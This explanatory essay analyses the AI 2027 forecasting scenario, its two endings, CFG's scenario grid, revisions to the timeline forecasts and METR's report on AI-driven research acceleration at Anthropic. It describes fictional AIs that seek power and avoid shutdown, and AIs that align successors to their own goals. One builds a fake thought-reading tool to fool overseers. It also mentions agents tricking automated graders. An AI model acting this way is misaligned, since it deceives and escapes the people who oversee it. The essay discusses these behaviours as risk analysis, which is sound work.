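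Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, makes algorithmic progress 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same. But it reasons in English, and OpenBrain does not train it to make that reasoning look nice, so people can see any substantial plotting. The researchers can now change the training, read the model's reasoning to find out which rules it adopted, and try again, which they could never do with Agent-4. By January 2028 this has produced Safer-2, which is aligned and still readable. Safer-3 has a more powerful design, and people cannot follow its reasoning. Safer-2 can, and the company relies on it to check Safer-3. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, the superintelligence.

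All this fits into a few months because AI does most of the intellectual work. The AI Futures Project estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it without AI. If Safer-1 sped up alignment research as much as it speeds up work on algorithms, two months would equal more than three years at the usual pace. The scenario does not establish that alignment research would speed up this much, and people still have to read the reports and argue about them because they do not fully trust the AI.

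To get the extra months, OpenBrain trains a weaker model and loses its lead over DeepCent. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Without this, the slowdown might have given the lead to a company whose AI is also misaligned.

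People survive in only one ending, but someone solves a large part of the alignment problem in both. In the race ending, Agent-4 wants its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and at first it knows as little as the humans do about how to do this. With 300,000 copies running at 60 times human speed, it succeeds by November. *AI 2027* notes that this research is very similar to what people would need to align Agent-5 to the company's rules. The scenario therefore treats alignment as a problem that enough capable researchers can largely solve within weeks, but OpenBrain's only researchers fast enough to do so in time are the AI systems it cannot trust.

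People with different views on alignment will object to different parts of this. Someone who thinks even superhuman researchers would need years to find the ideas alignment requires should doubt both the slowdown ending and that Agent-4 could align its successor so quickly. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce good goals has no reason to want a slowdown. The writers concluded from personal conversations that most people at the leading AI companies did not expect to need one.

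In the slowdown ending, the better of the two, the developers remain unsure whether they have succeeded because AI systems wrote most of the tests of Safer-4 and most of the argument that it is safe. In the race ending, Agent-5 produces equally convincing evidence, including a fake tool for reading its thoughts that passes every test but wrongly reports that the thoughts are harmless. The committee in one ending and the alignment team in the other both face a persuasive case that they cannot fully check, and the case happens to be sound in the slowdown ending.

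The writers acknowledged in an appendix that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and depends partly on luck. Lifland told AXRP that they had spent some time looking for a version in which people would still succeed if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they did not believe. They kept the hopeful ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming certain of disaster. They did not recommend it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they later proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

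### Confidence in the AI's goals

The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several kinds of goal that Agent-3 might end up with. It might follow the written rules, do what its developers meant by them, or pursue some distorted version of either. Or it might pursue whatever its training rewarded, things that coincided with reward during training, or things that help with almost any task, such as knowledge and influence.

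The story uses the last of these. Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing its power or being shut down. It cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Lifland recalled that the writers had given this kind of goal a probability of 10% or 20%, though he was not sure of the figure.

That figure covers only one form of misalignment. An AI that wanted only reward, or that followed a badly distorted version of its rules, would also be misaligned, and Lifland said the story depicts what the writers thought most likely on the broad question of misalignment. The low figure matters more for the later parts of the plot, in which Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 waits for power and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Systems with different goals might do none of these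 things, and might be easier or harder to catch.

### What a single path can show

The failed search for a robust slowdown shows what people can learn by writing one path in detail. Someone can say that the world should slow down until alignment is solved without saying who would agree to it or why China would go along. The writers had to answer those questions and could not do so to their own satisfaction. Their failure is evidence that no such path exists, but not proof, since four or five people with similar views might miss one. It still points to politics as a major obstacle, alongside the technical difficulty of alignment.

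A detailed scenario also gives critics specific assumptions to change. AI Futures Project changed two of its own in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In the new scenario, OpenBrain's two strongest American rivals are only a month behind, because the race looked closer by early 2026 than *AI 2027* had assumed. The scenario also changes what happens after OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned. Readers can compare the two scenarios and ask which events in *AI 2027* depended on OpenBrain's large lead.

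But a single path does not show how likely its outcome is, or how much the outcome depends on any one assumption. AI 2027 describes AI progressing over 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The writers thought this progress could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. The story shows only the twelve-month version, so readers have to work out for themselves whether OpenBrain would have caught Agent-4 sooner, or had time to replace it, at a different speed. The second ending shows what happens if one decision goes differently, but the speed of progress up to that decision is the same in both.

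### A grid of futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, overlapping with the writing of *AI 2027*. It started with 25 candidate factors, which it called parameters, and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict dangerous models.

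Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of values, discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. It then revised these with 20 outside experts. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among them, and *What 2026 Looks Like* had helped CFG decide which factors to track, so agreement between CFG's narratives and AI 2027 does not independently confirm either.

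CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. They vary along two main axes. The first is whether AI automates its own research and progress is fast, or progress is gradual and leads to narrower tools. The second is whether a single developer dominates or several compete. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against every scenario rather than prepare for the most likely one.

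One of the nine parameters is "scalable alignment", which CFG sets to yes if someone knows a method that reliably makes AI systems share their developers' goals, even once people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately. CFG treats alignment as less critical in futures where AI does not automate AI research, because the systems there are less capable and less able to act on their own. That seems reasonable for scenarios that end around 2030. Over a longer period it could mislead, since gradual progress might eventually produce systems just as capable while the alignment problem is still unsolved.

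CFG left sudden takeoff out of the nine parameters, reasoning that it would mainly make misalignment more likely. Speed plays a much larger role in *AI 2027*. Agent-3 works too fast for people to keep up, and a company decides to take the risk because of a two-month gap between it and its rival.

The contrast is clearest in Plateau, the most sceptical of the five scenarios about AI progress. In it, developers train AI agents with automated graders, and the agents learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the tasks. The agents remain unreliable, which, together with a shortage of good data and money, nearly halts progress by late 2026. *AI 2027* starts from a similar weakness in training, but its models become good enough at judging one another's work that training continues to improve them. The faults in what training rewards show up in the models' goals instead. The two projects therefore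 disagree about whether agents that cheat in training end up incompetent or competent and misaligned.

Evidence on the capability half of that question now favours *AI 2027*. In the AXRP interview, Filan put the latest time horizon for coding tasks at 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had probably been about 2 hours a year earlier. That increase is hard to reconcile with a plateau, though it provides little evidence about what goals the models have.

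In Plateau's more dangerous ending, people cause the harm. A research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful model that anyone can download, and hackers use the resulting uncensored versions to launch a wave of automated attacks. Elsewhere in the set, in an ending named for loss of control to AI, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032. Someone who read only *AI 2027* could easily overlook the danger of people misusing downloadable models, because the most capable models in that scenario stay inside two companies for most of the story.

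CFG's yes-or-no parameter for alignment shows only whether a method is known. A detailed story can also show who knows it and whether people have good reason to trust it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the developers have a working method but don't know for certain that it works. In the race ending, a method for aligning a superintelligence exists by November 2027, but Agent-4 is the one that has it.

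## How the dates behind AI 2027 were calculated and revised

The timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* started from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is usually given as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the most advanced models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

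According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. That length rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that task length had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

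The forecasters estimated when AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone, which is similar to the Automated Coder (AC) but somewhat more demanding. They chose the time horizon they thought such a system would need, calculated when the trend would reach it, and added time for the difficulties of real work that the benchmark leaves out. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an engineer at an AI company works in a huge codebase, often towards a goal that nobody has fully specified. An AI could therefore reach the required horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace the engineer.

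The size of this gap depends heavily on the type of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it estimated that the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a two- or threefold gap takes four to six months to close.

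### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Suppose AI's time horizon is one hour, roughly where the best models were when *AI 2027* came out. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

A work year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a one-hour horizon to a one-work-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. If an AC instead needs a horizon of three work years, or 6,000 hours, and each doubling takes 5.5 months, the total is 69 months.

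Most of the 25-month difference comes from the doubling time. Nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, but tripling it adds only 1.6 doublings, so an error in that estimate shifts the forecast relatively little.

The results change much more if the doubling time shrinks. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

| Required horizon | First doubling | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
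|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 4 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 6,000 hours | 5.5 months | 69 months | 40 months |
| No limit | 4 months | Never | 40 months |
| No limit | 5.5 months | Never | 55 months |

The horizon keeps growing but stays finite if its doubling time is constant, whereas if the doubling time shrinks, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 or 55 months. Forecasters call this second kind of growth superexponential.

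One argument for an infinite horizon is that people can work on projects of any length, so an AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task. If such an AI will ever exist, the horizon has to become infinite at some point, which would never happen if the doubling time stayed constant. It also seems likely that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project. But the dates depend on when the doubling time starts to shrink and by how much, and these arguments don't establish either.

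### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal objected to how the forecasters had built their model. One of the main objections was that the superexponential curve had too little support in either argument or data.

As the table shows, the forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. Choosing this curve therefore largely determines the date, and METR's measurement of how capable AI is today hardly affects it.

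titotal also objected to the presentation. The AI Futures Project had published the code for its simulations along with the story and its supplements, and titotal thought this made the story look like the product of rigorous modelling. Lifland's later account to AXRP, in which the story's dates came before the timelines supplement, partly supports this complaint.

Lifland released an updated model on 8 June 2025, after titotal had written most of the critique. titotal thought the update answered some of the objections but that most still stood.

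Lifland had not fully trusted the original model either. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Because the forecasters' own dates rested partly on judgement, refuting the model would not have refuted them. In August 2026 Lifland wrote in the AI Futures Project's quarterly update that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. The same update listed disagreement about superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it could lead to vastly different predictions, which concedes much of titotal's point about the curve.

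### A new model and three revisions

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced their separate models of timelines and takeoff with one, the AI Futures Model. It uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with improvements in algorithms. The forecasters use the time horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. The model then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that amount as it adds chips and staff and as AI takes over more of the work.

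The new model's date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to smaller assumed speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. So the delay came largely from a modelling correction rather than disappointing news about AI.

The forecasts have moved earlier at every update since then:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
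|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | New model with smaller early speed-ups |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as inputs |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a more demanding milestone than an AC.

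In April, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5, because METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued it. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon required for an AC, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. In the example above, Kokotajlo's two changes shorten the wait by 25 months, from 69 to 44. His actual median moved by only about a year and a half, partly because AI had already completed several of the doublings, leaving fewer to speed up.

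The April update also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did. The AI Futures Project did not put much weight on their views, but reasoned that it would have had good reason to doubt an AC by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected one.

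### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the forecasters added two ways of estimating when an AC would arrive, to avoid relying on time horizons alone. They gave the most weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help, so the forecasters assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Lifland and colleagues explained the method with a simplified version that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. The full model gives an uplift of 32 at AC in the median case, which would add only three or four months to the simplified estimate.

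The starting value matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. The average answer in Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 was 4. The same calculation gives an AC in about May 2029 if the uplift in August was 1.2, and in about September 2027 if it was 4.

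In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Kokotajlo pointed out that exaggeration in the answers would not affect the doubling time unless it was getting worse. That is a reasonable defence of the growth rate, but not of the starting value. Some of the rise from 1.25 to 4 may also come from comparing different groups and different kinds of average, since the earlier figure was the median answer from a group of heavy Claude Code users and the later one was a geometric mean.

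Other evidence suggested that an uplift of 2 was, if anything, too low. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

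The other new input was revenue. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extrapolated this relationship and guessed how much a company with an AC would earn. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected this to slow and used five- to sevenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, as well as on capability.

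All three methods gave similar dates for an AC, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had used each method, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three. He chose them before the dates were calculated, but the group acknowledged that existing views might have subconsciously biased his choices.

The three forecasters agreed fairly well on how soon an AC could arrive, but still disagreed widely on how long it might take if progress slowed. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for its arrival were January 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's were January 2027 and January 2050, with a median of January 2029, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Lifland worried that a shortage of good training data could slow progress. Halstead thought that AI's unreliable judgement and imperfect alignment might become the main obstacle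 to automating coding.

In the August update, the group also began to assume in its forecasts that AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. Before then, it had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down.

### How the scenario's predictions scored

*AI 2027* contains enough specific predictions to be checked against events. An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found progress about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, though it noted that the mid-2025 predictions were the easiest to verify.

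In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February how fast each measured quantity was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario, where 100% would mean that reality was keeping pace. Their overall estimate was about 65%, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the lower range was the better indicator.

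In AI 2027, takeoff runs from about January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 32 to 49 months after publication.

A contributor to the blog Second Thoughts pointed out a large shortfall within the 65% average. By the forecasters' own estimate, the uplift from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. Most of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are poor direct measures of how useful AI is. This was a serious objection because everything after early 2027 in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. However, revenue, which is a measure of real-world usefulness, supported the forecasters. It was at 80% of the prediction in the February scoring and later overtook it.

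By July the overall score had risen to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. At 75% of the story's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027. Uplift was still well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

The scenario's predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The forecasters considered the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the chapter for the middle of the year more of a miss. In the story, China has by then merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority, but there was no sign that this had happened. The fictional company OpenBrain has security good enough to keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, which the forecasters did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become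 as a public issue, at least according to the survey they had chosen to measure it. They were roughly right about the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which was about seven months, compared with six in the story.

### METR's report on Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's internal data on computing power, hiring and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not get to try the unreleased models themselves. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

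METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Citing METR's chart, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

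That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

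Including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the difference might arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely.

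Faster progress can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thought that other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but called this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

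Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the reasons for ruling out training compute, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that the redactions had affected its case, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The missing detail on bottlenecks matters particularly for forecasting, because METR's finding about them bears most directly on whether a trend will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

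In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

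### From twice the pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

The AI Futures Project needed to work out how much of the speedup in progress came from AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. Splitting the speedup on a logarithmic scale instead gives 1.74. Lifland and colleagues estimated 1.7, which they calculated to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, AI's effect on the speed of progress had been the measure furthest behind the scenario.

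Less than three months earlier, their own model had produced a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

How surprising the report is depends on which speedup in METR's range is correct. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, well within what Greenblatt expected. The large revision that followed therefore depends on METR's central estimate being roughly right and on a guess about AI's share of the increase.

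A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, showed why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

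Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not change, the pace of progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster therefore requires labour to speed up about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimated that the speed-up needed by now was tenfold. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 times on average in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

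In August, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2, which was far too low if Cotra's estimate is even roughly right. If the three-number calculation starts from an uplift of 10 in November 2026, only about one doubling remains, and an AC would arrive around April 2027.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this evidence into a date for a SAR:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
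|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
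| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can keep accelerating progress |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Relies on the few simulations that matched |

The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, and most fall in the second half of 2027. The simple extrapolations mostly assume that AI will not speed up its own development any further, so their dates are too late if it does. But most of the evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, and some of it is based on its staff's impressions. An error in METR's estimate, or something unusual about Anthropic, could move several of the dates in the same direction.

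The AI Futures Model normally runs many simulations, each with its own set of assumptions. For the filtered model, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when a SAR arrived in them. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company by September 2026. Such a system needs little further improvement to become a SAR, so the median arrival date is as early as February 2027.

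Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain. If the model leaves out something important, the surviving simulations may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. The forecasters found some sign of this when they added the condition that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May. This moved the dates later, because simulations that reach 1.7 by November usually have the speed-up growing faster than it did between those months. The forecasters looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

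The forecasters weighed these results with other evidence, and all of them thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. All these figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, although the forecasters were by then urging companies and governments to slow it.

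## What changes in AI 2027's conclusions when its dates change

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* shifted to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. Whether these changes should alter anyone's view of the danger depends on how much the scenario's argument relies on its dates.

In the argument underlying AI 2027's plot, AI automates AI research, and progress accelerates. Training leaves the AI with goals nobody intended. Rivalry discourages the leading company from pausing to fix this, and humans lose control.

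Suppose that AI automates AI research in 2032 instead of 2027 because the work proved harder than expected, and not because anyone chose to slow down. (Governments might also delay AI on purpose, through something like the verified US–China deal that Rodriguez and Cox describe in AI 2040.)

### Testing each step

AI would still automate AI research after a five-year delay, but the delay could easily grow longer. Companies have added computing power very quickly by spending more every year, but they cannot increase their spending at that rate for long. Some forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

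The acceleration is based on estimates that aren't tied to a particular year. The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* estimated that AI research would go about five times faster once AI could do all the coding, and about 25 times faster once it could do all the research. It also estimated that people working without AI would need about five years to get from the first point to the second. Critics doubt that skill at coding will turn into good research judgement, but that doubt applies equally to a takeoff in 2032.

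In AI 2027, the AI's unintended goals come from training that rewards success at long tasks much more than it rewards honesty. If developers still train AI this way in 2032, they should expect the same result. The extra years help only if someone uses them to improve the training or to find a reliable way to check what goals it produced. Developers might also have switched to a different kind of AI by then, which could be easier or harder to align.

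A developer that pauses loses ground to its rivals, and it loses more when AI is progressing faster. With Agent-4, overall AI progress is about 25 times faster, so OpenBrain's two-month lead over its Chinese rival equals about four years of progress at the ordinary pace. If AI were only tripling the pace, the same lead would equal six months. This calculation doesn't depend on the year, but nobody knows who will be ahead in 2032 or by how much. Some readers doubted that one company would have a clear lead even in 2027, because researchers change employers, publish results and talk to one another at parties.

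Whether humans lose control depends partly on the length of takeoff, because a longer takeoff gives them more time to notice the problem and respond. When takeoff starts also matters. If it starts later, governments and companies could use the extra years to prepare, but they might also give AI a larger role in the economy and the armed forces.

| Step in the argument | What it mainly depends on | If takeoff starts in 2032 |
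|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Calendar date | It happens later, perhaps much later |
| Progress accelerates | Length of takeoff | It could be faster or slower |
| Training produces unintended goals | How developers train AI, whatever the date or speed | No change unless training or testing improves |
| Rivalry discourages delay | Lead over rivals and speed of takeoff | It depends on who is ahead |
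| Humans lose control | Length of takeoff, and preparation beforehand | Less likely if people prepare |

Moving the date therefore changes the conditions under which the later steps happen, but it does not refute the argument. People disagree about whether the new conditions would be better.

### Would five more years help?

A commenter on a draft of Carlsmith's report argued that powerful AI would be much more dangerous if it arrived early. Carlsmith had put the risk at about 10% once such AI was possible and companies had strong incentives to build it. The commenter thought the risk should be at least 50% if such AI became possible by 2035. The commenter expected few or no warning shots (smaller failures that alarm people before a catastrophic one), less time for influential people to start taking the danger seriously, and governments no more competent than they had been during the Covid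 pandemic. Takeoff would probably be fast too, because if a modest increase in scale had been enough to produce powerful AI, a little more might take it far beyond human ability.

The commenter conceded that whether AI systems try to deceive people does not depend on the date. That fits the test above, in which an early date affects the speed of events and the quality of the response but not the AI's goals.

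Carlsmith replied that powerful AI by 2035 would not necessarily mean a fast takeoff. A company might build a system just capable enough to be dangerous but be unable to scale it up quickly into one far better than people at every task. Carlsmith also expected warning shots whether AI came before or after 2035. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026 gives the commenter's view of takeoff some support. But the finding concerns only the early stage of acceleration, and Carlsmith questioned how far the acceleration would go.

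In a 2022 discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a commenter described a possible world with slower AI progress. In 2035, humans are still in control, and cheap, capable AI systems are changing the economy. The systems lack some ability that would make them an existential threat, such as pursuing long-term goals. They cause minor disasters, which lead policymakers to act. There have been 13 more years of alignment research, and ten times as many top alignment researchers have at least five years' experience. The commenter gave this world a better than even chance of turning out well.

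Most of those advantages come from years of living with AI that is useful but not yet very dangerous, and a later date does not guarantee those years. If AI stagnated until 2031 and then improved suddenly, researchers would have had more time, but the public would have seen few warning shots and lawmakers might have lost interest.

A later takeoff could also start with far more computing power. *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast described a company running 200,000 copies of an AI researcher on a fifth of its computing power. If computing power doubled every year, the same share could run 6.4 million copies five years later, provided each copy needed no more than before. But AI may arrive late because it needs more computing power, which would cancel some of the increase.

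In *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, Forethought nevertheless expects later takeoffs to be slower. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs or chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster of these processes first, so a takeoff that starts later is more likely to depend on producing chips, which takes longer than improving software.

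More competitors could make it harder to agree on a pause. Forethought sees a substantial possibility that China will be ahead if automation comes in 2035, and gives China and the US about even odds of leading if it comes in 2045. It also points out that many people who work on AI safety have close ties to the companies now in the lead. If other companies or a government project took the lead, those people would probably have less influence on the systems that matter.

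The value of extra research time depends on when the useful research becomes possible. Bostrom's "safety windfall", for example, comes only once researchers have AGI to study. In an online debate about takeoff speeds, one participant argued that trying methods on weaker systems soon stops helping, because those systems do not show the problems most likely to be fatal, but that time would still help researchers develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI. The participant also expected AI to become good at the hard parts of alignment research around the time it became good at AI research generally, when takeoff would already be starting. Another participant replied that AI might automate half of both kinds of work before then, and that a leading company could choose to use its AI for alignment first.

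One early reviewer of *AI 2027* thought this kind of objection had weakened because researchers were now doing useful alignment work on existing models. That is a good reason to want more time, but the results may not hold for superhuman systems.

### Risk estimates for different dates

The same reviewer recalled hearing Kokotajlo say he was much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030 than before, but gave no quotation or probabilities. The reviewer thought, but wasn't certain, that Kokotajlo said this on a podcast hosted by Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov. The Win-Win Podcast's *#39* (2025) is an interview with Kokotajlo released the day *AI 2027* came out.

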